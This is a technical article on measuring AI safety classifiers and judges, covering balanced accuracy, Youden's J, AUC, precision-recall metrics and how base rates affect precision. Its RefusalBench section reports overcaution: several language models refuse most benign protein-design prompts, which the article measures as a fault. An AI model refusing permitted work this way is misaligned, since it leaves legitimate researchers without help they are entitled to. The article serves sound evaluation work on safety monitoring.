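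However, with the step function, the value for guessing would depend on how often the classifier flags prompts. A verdict decided by a coin toss would get 0.25, and one that flags a random 10% of prompts would get 0.09. With straight lines, guessing always gets 0.5. Balanced accuracy is also easy to explain and works well for comparing verdicts with each other. A sensible compromise is to keep the straight-line number but call it balanced accuracy, and to report the TPR and FPR next to it. Readers then won't mistake it for a threshold-independent measure.

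### Ranking models by what they refuse

A language model's refusal is also a kind of verdict on the request. Benchmarks often rank models by refusal rate, but a model can rank high by refusing everything. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used Youden's J to check whether models refuse the right requests.

They wrote 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 groups of three that share a task but differ in the target protein. In one group, the model has to design a molecule that binds to a human protein (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) or a bacterial toxin on a US government control list (dual-use). In May 2026, 19 models answered every prompt five times, and language models from other companies classified the answers. The table shows some of the results. J is the refusal rate for dual-use prompts minus the rate for benign ones.

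| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | All refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
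| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate but ranks 13th by J, while Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate and first by J. The two Claude models show most clearly how the measures differ. Opus 4.7 refuses more often than Opus 4.5, but its J is 65% lower. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the increase comes entirely from benign and borderline prompts.

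J gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, which an operator may not want. Grok 4.20 answered 18% of the dual-use prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered none, but Sonnet refused 32% of the benign ones. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, Sonnet does better if answering a dual-use prompt counts more than 1.6 times as much as refusing a benign one.

A bigger problem is that it isn't clear whether models should refuse the dual-use prompts. These prompts have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a molecule that binds to a toxin could work as an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore also wrote 15 prompts that explicitly ask for help with something harmful, which any well-calibrated model should refuse. The online leaderboard for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* calculates J from these 15 prompts instead of the dual-use ones.

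This changes the ranking a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the 15 prompts, and its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, which moves it from eighth to second among the 19 original models. GPT-5.4 Mini's J falls from 0.38 to 0.06 because it refused only 11% of the 15 prompts. Both versions are called Youden's J, so a reader can't tell from the name which prompts count as dangerous. The second version seems closer to what most people mean by safety, but it depends on only 15 dangerous prompts.

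J also ignores the borderline prompts. Treating the three tiers as graded labels and computing Somers' D seems like a natural solution, but it doesn't help with verdicts. If a model refuses shares *b*, *m* and *d* of the benign, borderline and dual-use prompts, and there are equally many of each, then

D = [(*m* − *b*) + (*d* − *m*) + (*d* − *b*)]/3 = ⅔(*d* − *b*).

The borderline refusal rate cancels out of the graded D, so D is always two thirds of J. GPT-5.5 refused fewer borderline prompts (51.9%) than benign ones (57.9%), but this error doesn't affect the graded D. The evaluator therefore has to report the refusal rate for each tier.

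Finally, J depends on which answers count as refusals, just as it depends on where a score is cut. Weidener and colleagues classified answers into five categories, including partial compliance, in which the model helps but leaves out important parts. Models partially complied more often on benign prompts than on dual-use ones, so counting partial compliance as refusal lowers J for all models together from 0.22 to 0.17.

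### Ratings that pile up on a few values

A language model that rates danger from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10 may use only a few of the values. If it gives the top rating to most of the dangerous items and many of the benign ones, the AUC counts every pair of a dangerous and a benign item with that rating as a tie.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, tested nearly 20 methods of judging whether a response is harmful. For each harmful prompt, they collected four harmful responses and eight harmless ones:

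- three safe responses, such as a refusal
- three irrelevant responses, which answer a different harmful prompt
- two useless responses, one that only repeats the prompt and one that promises to help but stops after a sentence like "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide"

Four of the methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with different instructions. One set of instructions asked for a rating on a five-point scale. With these instructions, GPT-4o consistently gave empty promises the maximum of 5, and responses that only repeated the prompt averaged 4.66. Any rating other than 5 is at least one point lower, so at least about two thirds of the ratings for repeated prompts must have been exactly 5. Harmful responses that refused at first and then complied, produced with one jailbreak technique, averaged only 4.01.

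The published results also show how often the ratings tied. Yang and colleagues gave a method one point for each prompt where all four harmful responses scored above the empty promise, and half a point where the lowest of them tied with it. The five-point judge averaged 0.128. No harmful response could score above an empty promise's 5, so all of the judge's points must have come from ties. All four harmful responses therefore got a 5 on about 26% of the prompts, and at least one scored lower on the other 74%. On a test set of only harmful responses and empty promises, this judge's AUC could not exceed 0.5.

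More explicit instructions help with only some of these errors. When the judge was given instructions from StrongREJECT, another benchmark, to treat irrelevant or unspecific responses as refusals, repeated prompts averaged only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with a yes/no prompt from JailbreakBench, GPT-4o still flagged about 96% of the empty promises, even though the prompt includes an explicit instruction to classify such responses as safe.

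The best result overall came from ROUGE, a metric that counts how many words of a reference text appear in the response. One version scored 0.823, against 0.750 for the best GPT-4o judge. ROUGE needs a harmful reference answer to the same prompt, so it can't replace a safety classifier in a deployed system. Unlike an AUC, Yang and colleagues' measure gives no credit for ties and, for each prompt, compares only the lowest-scoring harmful response with the highest-scoring harmless one. A single bad rating can therefore make a method lose all credit for that prompt, while in an AUC it would affect only some of the pairs.

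### Getting a finer score

If the evaluator has access to the probabilities behind a classifier's verdicts, the simplest solution is to use them as scores, as Chu and colleagues did with Llama Guard. Their comparison of two versions of TWGuard shows why this is useful. Both were trained on balanced data, but one also had additional artificial examples of unsafe prompts. The extra examples reduced the FPR from 0.017 to 0.009, but recall also fell, from 0.977 to 0.962. On this test set, that means four fewer false alarms and two more missed prompts. The area under the precision-recall curve, which uses the scores, was almost the same for both versions, 0.952 without the examples and 0.950 with them. The extra examples seem to have made the classifier less likely to flag prompts, without improving how it ranks them, which the verdicts alone couldn't have shown.

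Even with access to the probabilities, this approach has limits for guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoning has often settled the answer by then, so the probability may be close to 0 or 1 for nearly every prompt.

When a model gives a rating, the evaluator can average all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose a model gives 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to 5 for one prompt, and 5% to 3 and 95% to 4 for another. It would most likely write "4" both times, but the weighted ratings are 4.4 and 3.95. The weighted rating can hide uncertainty, because a prompt gets a 3 whether the model splits its probability equally between 1 and 5 or puts it all on 3. The method is harder to use on a scale from 0 to 100, because a model may write a number like 87 as two separate tokens.

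Finer scores from probabilities don't always rank better than coarse ones. In a separate comparison on the same hardware, Sabbaghan and Caragea found an average AUC of 0.761 for the language model's probabilities and 0.760 for its seven-level score. A well-designed scale with a few levels may capture most of the distinctions the model can make.

An evaluator who can't see a classifier's probabilities can run it several times and average the results. Yang and colleagues ran each judge three times, so a yes/no judge could give 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. One response that described how to steal a neighbour's puppy got 0.67 because the judge called it harmful in two of three runs. Each extra run takes more compute, and repetition helps only if the answers vary. On RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made the same decision in 697 of 703 matched trials, which suggests that running either again would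 add little.

Averaging a few runs also does little to separate prompts that are almost never or almost always flagged. If a classifier flags one prompt 2% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, five runs will most likely give 0 for both, since even the first prompt has about a 90% chance of passing all five. Averaging doesn't correct consistent errors either, so the judge that flags 96% of empty promises will still flag them after a hundred runs.

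### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

If the evaluator can't get a finer score from one classifier, they can make the other one coarser by applying a threshold to its continuous score. The result depends on the threshold, and a fair choice is the one at which both classifiers have the same FPR. The difference in J is then the difference in TPR, and the difference in AUC is half of that.

This can reverse a comparison based on the AUC. Suppose a second classifier ranks two dangerous prompts first, then two benign, two dangerous and four benign. It orders 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.833, higher than the example verdict's 0.792. But at one false alarm, the verdict catches three of the four dangerous prompts and the second classifier catches two. If the second classifier's ranking is turned into a verdict with that same FPR, its AUC drops to 0.667.

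The evaluator can plot the continuous classifier's ROC curve and mark the verdict as a single point. If the point is above the curve, the verdict catches more dangerous prompts than the continuous classifier does at the same FPR. This avoids Muschelli's objection because it doesn't need lines from the point to the corners. This comparison doesn't establish which classifier would be better at another FPR, and a customer who needs fewer false alarms can't adjust the verdict anyway.

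The comparison can be fragile if the verdict causes very few false alarms. TWGuard, for example, wrongly flagged only one of 532 safe prompts. To match that, the evaluator would have to set the other classifier's threshold just above its second-highest score for a safe prompt, so one wrong label among the safe prompts could change the result considerably. The evaluator could instead match the TPR and compare false alarms. The threshold would then not depend on a single safe prompt, but the false-alarm counts may still be too small to tell two good classifiers apart.

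## Evaluating when dangerous requests are rare

A test set may contain as many dangerous prompts as benign ones, while in real traffic perhaps one request in a thousand, or one in a hundred thousand, is dangerous. The AUC stays the same across these base rates if the scores within each class stay similar, but precision can fall from almost 99% to less than 0.1%. Average precision, which many researchers recommend for rare positives, also depends on the base rate, so evaluators can't directly compare values from test sets with different proportions of dangerous prompts.

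### How precision falls

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of dangerous requests and 1% of benign ones. The table shows how it would classify a million requests at each of three base rates, with the same AUC in every row.

| Base rate | Dangerous requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

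If π is the base rate, then

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

precision/(1 − precision) = (TPR/FPR) × π/(1 − π).

Here the true positive rate is 90 times the false positive rate, so a flag multiplies the odds that a request is dangerous by 90. If 1 in 1,000 requests is dangerous, a flag raises the odds from 1:999 to 90:999, or about 1:11. The operator gets about 11 false alarms for every dangerous request the classifier catches. If 1 in 100,000 requests is dangerous, the operator gets about 1,100 false alarms per catch.

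Catching more dangerous requests hardly improves precision. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, raising the TPR from 90% to 100% would increase precision from 0.09% to 0.10%. For half of the flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut the FPR from 1% to about 9 in a million.

Low precision matters less in the first stage of a cascade, which only sends requests on for a closer look. Anthropic's probe, for example, escalates about 5.5% of traffic. If 1 in 1,000 requests were dangerous and the probe caught them all, only 0.1/5.5 = 1.8% of the escalated requests would be dangerous.

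The second stage of a cascade therefore works at a higher base rate than the first. If the classifier in the table were the first stage, it would raise the base rate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. A second classifier with the same TPR and FPR on the escalated requests would reach a precision of 7.5%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the second classifier is more likely to flag a benign request that the first has flagged than other benign requests. An evaluator should measure the second stage's FPR on escalated requests, not on ordinary traffic.

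### Finding a realistic base rate

To predict precision in use, an evaluator needs the base rate of dangerous requests in real traffic, which is hard to measure. Chu and colleagues say that the proportion of unsafe prompts in their Taiwanese data pool, 7.18%, reflects the natural distribution in conversations with AI. But a language model generated 633 of the 1,302 unsafe prompts, and 621 of the other 669 came from a discussion forum.

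Their one source of real conversations with an AI assistant suggests a much lower rate. Automated tools selected 930 suspicious prompts from its 21,012 different prompts, and human annotators labeled 48 of the 930 unsafe. If the tools missed no unsafe prompts, the base rate was 48/21,012, or 0.23%. An evaluator who looked only at the 930 selected prompts would get 5.2%.

The next table applies the precision formula to the TPR and FPR that Chu and colleagues measured for Llama Guard and TWGuard.

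| Base rate | Llama Guard | TWGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (test set) | 84% | 99% |
| 7.18% (whole data pool) | 62% | 97% |
| 0.23% (conversations with the assistant) | 4.7% | 53% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.02% | 0.5% |

At the base rate of the conversations, about 19 in 20 of Llama Guard's flags and about half of TWGuard's would be wrong, although both classifiers look usable on the test set. TWGuard's figure is uncertain because its FPR comes from a single false alarm among 532 safe prompts. With two false alarms, its precision in the third row would be 36%.

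These calculations also assume that the TPR and FPR are the same in real traffic as on the test set. If a larger share of the harmless requests in real traffic sound alarming, such as questions about crime novels or computer security, the FPR will be higher and precision lower.

An operator could try to work out the base rate from the share of traffic that a classifier flags:

π = (share flagged − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

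This works poorly when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose the classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags 1.05% of traffic. The formula gives a base rate of 1 in 1,780. But if the true FPR is 1.04%, the base rate is only about 1 in 8,900. Very few test sets are large enough to tell these two FPRs apart. Reporting precision for several plausible base rates is safer than relying on one estimate.

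### Two complaints about the AUC

Having many more negatives than positives doesn't distort the AUC. Every pair in the AUC contains one item from each class, so the larger class can't outweigh the smaller one. In the ten-prompt example, the AUC stays at 0.854 with ten copies of each benign prompt. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for classifying imbalanced data, nevertheless warns that the abundant normal samples may dominate the AUC. Critics often combine this complaint with a different one.

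Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, used simulations to test how class imbalance affects ranking metrics. They drew scores for negatives from a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and scores for positives from one with a mean of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, to represent a poor, a middling and a good classifier. Each dataset had 10,000 items, with 1, 9 or 99 negatives for each positive, and each simulation was run 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUC and the order of the classifiers stayed the same at all three ratios, but the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically.

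The other complaint, that the AUC doesn't show how many flags are false, is correct. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the AUC because even a small FPR can produce many false positives when negatives are common.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, describe a simulated classifier that finds 500 of 1,000 positives at an FPR of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, it has 160 false positives, and about three quarters of its flags are correct. With 10,000 negatives, it has 1,600 false positives, and only about a quarter of its flags are correct. Both results are the same point on the ROC curve. They conclude that the ROC curve does not show the classifier's poor performance on the second dataset.

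Richardson and colleagues disagree with this conclusion. They argue that the classifier separates the two classes equally well on both datasets, and that anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from the TPR and FPR on the ROC curve. This is a good defence of the curve but a weaker one of the AUC alone, because the AUC doesn't give the TPR and FPR at any threshold.

### The precision-recall curve and average precision

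The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The table lists the curve's points for the ten prompts, first as they are and then with ten copies of each benign prompt.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision, 6 benign prompts | Precision, 60 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1/4 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 2/4 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 2/4 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
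| 0.60 | 3/4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/13 = 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 3/4 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/23 = 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 4/4 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/34 = 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 4/4 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/44 = 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 4/4 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 4/54 = 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 4/4 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/64 = 0.06 |

Unlike recall, precision can go up or down as the threshold falls. It rises at 0.60 because the newly flagged prompt is dangerous.

Average precision summarizes the curve in one number. At each threshold, the evaluator multiplies precision by the recall gained since the previous threshold, and then adds up the results:

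average precision = Σ (recall now − recall before) × precision now.

For the ten prompts, recall rises by 1/4 at each of the thresholds 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, so average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.571)/4 = 0.830. With ten copies of each benign prompt, average precision falls to (1 + 1 + 0.231 + 0.118)/4 = 0.587, even though the classifier's scores are unchanged.

A random ranking has an average precision close to the base rate, which is 0.40 for the original prompts and 0.06 with the copies. The usual corrections for this baseline don't work. Subtracting it gives 0.43 for the original set and 0.52 for the larger one. Dividing by it gives 2.1 and 9.4. Rescaling so that the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect ranking becomes 1 gives 0.72 and 0.56. The first two corrections make the same classifier look better on the larger set, and the third makes it look worse. Richardson and colleagues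 tried all three on their simulated data and found that none removed the effect of the base rate, because the size of the effect depends on the classifier.

Evaluators can instead recalculate average precision for one chosen base rate. This function applies the precision formula at every threshold:

```python
def average_precision(scores, labels, base_rate):   # label 1 = dangerous
    m = sum(labels)
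    n = len(labels) - m
    total = last_tpr = 0
    for t in sorted(set(scores), reverse=True):
        tpr = sum(s >= t and y == 1 for s, y in zip(scores, labels)) / m
        fpr = sum(s >= t and y == 0 for s, y in zip(scores, labels)) / n
        true_flags = base_rate * tpr
        false_flags = (1 - base_rate) * fpr
        total += (tpr - last_tpr) * true_flags / (true_flags + false_flags)
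        last_tpr = tpr
    return total
```

For the ten prompts, it returns 0.830 at a base rate of 0.4, 0.587 at 0.0625 and 0.502 at 0.001. The last value is misleading because two of the four dangerous prompts score higher than all six benign ones, so their precision stays at 1 however low the base rate gets. Among thousands of real benign requests, a few would probably score above 0.80 and lower the result. At a low base rate, average precision depends mostly on the rare benign requests with very high scores, and a small test set can't show how a classifier handles them.

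The benign prompts also matter in another way. Instead of copying all six, the evaluator could add 54 very easy ones, such as requests for recipes, that all score 0.01. The base rate would be the same as with the copies, but the two metrics would change places:

| Test set | Base rate | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten original prompts | 40% | 0.854 | 0.830 |
| Ten copies of each benign prompt | 6.25% | 0.854 | 0.587 |
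| 54 easy benign prompts added | 6.25% | 0.985 | 0.830 |

The easy prompts raise the AUC because every dangerous prompt outscores all of them. They don't affect average precision because the classifier has already found every dangerous prompt before the threshold falls to 0.01. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern in real antibody data. They think it explains why some ecologists concluded that imbalance inflates the AUC. When researchers use a larger map to test a model of where a species lives, they may mostly add places where the species obviously couldn't live. The higher AUC then comes from the easier negatives, not the imbalance itself.

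### Ties and conflicting software

Tied scores cause more confusion for average precision than for the AUC, because software packages differ in how they connect points on the precision-recall curve. At a threshold of 0.5, the example classifier flags three of the four dangerous prompts and one of the six benign ones. Using only this yes-or-no result as the score gives two points on the curve, one with recall 0.75 and precision 0.75, and the other with recall 1 and precision 0.4.

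| Method | Result for the verdict |
|---|---|
| Steps, as in the formula for average precision | 0.66 |
| Smooth curve through the expected counts | 0.69 |
| Average over all random orders of the tied prompts | 0.77 |
| Straight lines (trapezoids), starting from a precision of 1 | 0.80 |
| Row order | 0.58 to 0.95 |

If ties are broken by row order, the result is 0.95 when the dangerous prompts come first in the file and 0.58 when they come last. The original scores have an average precision of 0.830, so the trapezoidal rule makes it look as though reducing the scores to a verdict lost almost nothing.

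For the AUC, straight lines between points give exactly the average over all random orders. They don't work for precision, as Davis and Goadrich explain in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (2006). In their example, a classifier flags 5 positives and 5 negatives at one threshold, and 10 positives and 30 negatives at the next. Between the two, each additional positive comes with five more negatives on average. Precision at the sixth positive is therefore 6/16 = 0.375, while a straight line would put it at 0.45.

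The error can be large when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich describe a dataset with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, and a classifier with one point on its precision-recall curve, at a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. The classifier finds 2% of the positives and guesses the rest, but joining this point to the end of the curve with a straight line gives an area of 0.50, about 16 times the correct area of 0.031.

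Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, examined ten tools that calculate the area under the precision-recall curve. They estimated that more than 3,000 published studies had used these tools. For one classifier that predicted whether a cell from a blood sample was a certain type of immune cell, the ten tools produced six different values between 0.416 and 0.684. Tools that joined the points on the curve with steps generally gave the lowest values, and tools that used straight lines generally gave the highest. Most of the tools agreed on the AUC.

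The choice of tool also changed the rankings in competitions. In a challenge to predict a complication of pregnancy, Chen and colleagues ranked 13 teams with each tool and setting. One team came first in three cases, tenth in four and last in seven. The values from two of the tools, PerfMeas and MLeval, had a correlation of −0.76, so teams that did well with one tended to do badly with the other. In another challenge, which had 29 entries, one entry came second with one of these tools and twenty-fifth with the other.

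PerfMeas is one of the tools that break ties by row order. In scikit-learn, `average_precision_score` uses steps, while passing the points of the precision-recall curve to the general `auc` function joins them with straight lines. Chen and colleagues looked at versions from August 2023, so some tools may have changed since. They recommend avoiding straight lines and reporting the tool, its version and its method. An evaluator can test an unfamiliar tool on the example verdict and compare the result with the table above.

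### The dispute over which metric to use

According to Richardson and colleagues, the widespread preference for precision-recall curves seems to go back to a remark by Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" when one class is much larger than the other. Davis and Goadrich showed two cancer-detection algorithms whose ROC curves looked about equally good, though one had a clearly better precision-recall curve.

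But Davis and Goadrich also proved that if one classifier's ROC curve is never below another's on a given dataset, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either, and vice versa. This is because, at the same recall, the classifier with fewer false positives has both the lower FPR and the higher precision. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank two classifiers differently only if the classifiers' curves cross.

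When the curves cross, AUC and precision-recall area can rank classifiers very differently. Davis and Goadrich describe two classifiers on a dataset with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One has an AUC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514. The other has a higher AUC, 0.875, but a precision-recall area of only 0.038.

Two other rankings of the ten prompts show why this matters. Classifier X puts two dangerous prompts first, then all six benign ones, then the other two dangerous ones. Classifier Y, from the earlier example of crossing ROC curves, puts one benign prompt ahead of all four dangerous ones.

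| | AUC | Average precision at a base rate of 50% | at 6.25% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.528 | 0.500 |
| Classifier Y | 0.833 | 0.756 | 0.194 | 0.004 |

Y has slightly higher average precision than X on a balanced test set. At lower base rates, X has much higher average precision, even though it ranks half of the dangerous prompts below every benign one. X would be the better choice for a system that blocks requests, if false alarms are unacceptable. Y would be better as the first stage of a cascade, because it catches all four dangerous prompts if the operator accepts an FPR of one in six.

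Reversals like this are a reason to be careful with balanced test sets. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared how different metrics rank methods for predicting missing connections in networks. With ten negatives for each positive, the AUC and the precision-recall area often ranked the methods considerably differently. The study warns that conclusions from balanced test sets may be wrong for tasks where positives are naturally rare.

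Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar disagreement when they tested tools that search a worm's genome for a certain kind of gene. Only 111 of 13,555 candidates were real. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and a precision-recall area of 0.106. The precision-recall areas make it much easier to see that neither tool would give a biologist a reliable list of genes. But MiRFinder's advantage comes from the candidates it ranks near the top, so a biologist who wanted to miss as few genes as possible might still prefer RNAmicro.

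### What McDermott and colleagues showed

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rare positives are not in themselves a reason to prefer the precision-recall area. They write both metrics as averages over the scores of the positives. For a safety classifier, let *t* be the score of a random dangerous prompt, and let F(*t*) be the share of all prompts that score above *t*. If no scores are tied,

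AUC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(*t*)/F(*t*)].

E stands for the average over all dangerous prompts. In the second formula, (1 − π) × FPR(*t*)/F(*t*) is the share of flags that are false at the threshold *t*. In the ten-prompt example, the four dangerous prompts have FPRs of 0, 0, 1/6 and 5/12 if the tied benign prompt counts as half a false alarm. Their average is 0.146, so the AUC is 0.854. The false shares are 0, 0, 1/4 and 3/7 if the tied prompt counts in full. Their average is 0.170, so the average precision is 0.830.

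Apart from the base rate, which is the same for every classifier on a test set, the only difference is the division by F(*t*). A false alarm therefore counts heavily when the classifier flags few prompts, because F(*t*) is small, and counts little when it flags many. The AUC gives false alarms the same weight in both cases.

McDermott and colleagues make this precise by looking at mistakes in which a benign prompt ranks directly above a dangerous one. Swapping the two always raises the AUC by the same amount, but it raises the precision-recall area more when the mistake is nearer the top. Suppose a test set has 2 dangerous and 998 benign prompts, and the dangerous ones rank 2nd and 500th. Moving either up one place raises the AUC by 1/1,996, or 0.0005. Moving the 2nd-ranked prompt up raises average precision from 0.252 to 0.502, while moving the 500th-ranked prompt up raises it by only 0.000004.

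This weighting could also affect some groups of users more than others. McDermott and colleagues prove that if one group has a much lower base rate than another and its scores are perfectly calibrated, the correction that most improves the precision-recall area will almost certainly be within the group with the higher base rate. The proof applies as the lower base rate approaches zero.

They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and an overall AUC of about 0.85. In one experiment, they fixed whichever mistake most improved the chosen metric and repeated this 50 times. In another, they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways, kept the best version, and repeated this 25 times. They ran each experiment on 20 random datasets. When they selected by AUC, both groups improved by similar amounts. When they selected by the area under the precision-recall curve, the group with the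 higher base rate improved much more, and in the shuffling experiment the ranking within the group with the lower base rate got worse.

The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four datasets, including records on criminal reoffending and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. Selecting models by the precision-recall area tended to favour the group with the higher base rate when the base rates differed more, but gave mixed results when they were similar. Across the eight comparisons, the effect was mild and tended to be larger where the base rates differed more (a rank correlation of 0.905).

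A developer of safety classifiers could have the same problem with topics instead of groups of people. If 5% of cybersecurity questions were dangerous but only 1% of biology questions were, choosing between versions of a classifier by average precision might lead the developer to pick one that is better at detecting requests about cyberattacks but worse at detecting requests about biological weapons. Calculating the metric separately for each topic would reveal this.

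McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the area under the precision-recall curve better than the AUC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve for such data but never said the area under it was the better metric.

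They recommend the AUC for comparing models when nobody knows how people will use them, and when missing a positive is very harmful. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern. Their example is choosing a few promising molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

For an operator who can tolerate only a 1% FPR, the TPR at that FPR measures a classifier's usefulness more directly than the AUC or average precision. This is true even though the advice above seems to favour the AUC for safety classifiers, since missing a request for a biological weapon is very harmful. At most 0.01 of the AUC comes from the part of the ROC curve that matters to this operator. Average precision puts more weight on the top of the ranking, but how much more depends on the base rate and the classifier, not on what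 the operator can tolerate.

Researchers in other fields still disagree about which metric to use when positives are rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) sees no grounds for calling the AUC misleading and warns against confusing how rare a condition is with how harmful a mistake would be. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study on detecting a rare heart condition, selects its models by average precision because doctors would mostly look at the top of the list. It also reports the AUC, since average precision isn't comparable between datasets with different base rates. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* rejects both metrics and maximizes recall under a limit on the share of flags that are false. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers could use the same approach, but would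 have to recalculate the threshold whenever the base rate changed.

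## Measuring detection at low false-alarm rates

An operator who can refuse at most one harmless request in a thousand uses only the leftmost thousandth of the ROC curve. The AUC barely reflects that part of the curve. The true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate reflects it better, but measuring that rate takes many benign prompts.

### How few false alarms a service can accept

Almost all traffic to an AI system is benign, so the FPR largely determines how many requests get refused or sent to reviewers. If a million requests arrive each day and reviewers can read 200 of them, the FPR has to stay below 0.02%.

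Anthropic has published a figure from real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran the production version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of them. This was a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it, so 0.05% is the share of queries the system would have refused. It is the developer's own figure, and it counts every flagged query, including any that really were dangerous. If π is the base rate,

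flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

If 1 in 10,000 queries were dangerous and the system caught 80% of them, correct flags would make up 0.008% of traffic, and the FPR would be about 0.042%. As long as dangerous queries are rare, the FPR can't be much above 0.05%. An operator can therefore estimate an upper limit for the FPR without labelling any traffic, but can't estimate the TPR this way.

The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. In 2025, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for its original classifiers. A later implementation of the same design flagged 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate systems flagged 0.038% and 0.036%, both lower than the final system's rate. These systems guarded different Claude models, so their traffic may have differed. The final system's clearest advantage over the intermediate ones is that it needs far less compute.

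### A higher AUC with fewer detections

Suppose two classifiers have ROC curves made of straight lines. Classifier X's curve rises from the origin to a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 1%, then runs straight to the top right corner. Classifier Y's curve reaches a TPR of only 10% at an FPR of 1%, but 98% at an FPR of 15%, and then runs to the corner. Adding up the areas under the lines gives

X: 0.004 + 0.891 = 0.895

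Y: 0.0005 + 0.0756 + 0.8415 = 0.918.

Y has the higher AUC, but at an FPR of 1% it detects only one eighth as many dangerous requests as the other classifier. The curves cross at an FPR of 12.5%, and Y detects more over the remaining seven eighths of the horizontal axis.

| FPR | TPR of X | TPR of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 10% |
| 5.5% | 81% | 38% |
| 12.5% | 82% | 82% |
| 15% | 83% | 98% |

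If 100 of a million requests are dangerous, an FPR of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms. At that rate, X catches 80 of the dangerous requests and Y catches 10. Catching 80 with Y would produce about 121,000 false alarms. X would still be the better first stage for a cascade that escalates 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's does. Y would be better only if the second stage could handle more than about one in eight requests.

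### TPR at a fixed FPR

To measure the TPR at a fixed FPR, the evaluator chooses a limit α on the FPR, lowers the threshold as far as possible without exceeding it, and records the TPR. With *n* benign prompts, the limit allows *k* false alarms, where *k* is α*n* rounded down. If no scores are tied, the threshold is just above the (*k* + 1)th-highest benign score.

With 750 benign prompts and a limit of 1%, *k* is 7, so the actual FPR is 0.93%. Some evaluators interpolate between 7 and 8 false alarms to get a value for exactly 1%. In the ten-prompt example, a single false alarm means an FPR of 17%, so the TPR at an FPR of 1% is the TPR with no false alarms, which is 2/4.

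*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, December 2024) counts the ROC curve among the "deployment-focused metrics" for IBM's guard models. An ROC curve shows the TPR at any FPR.

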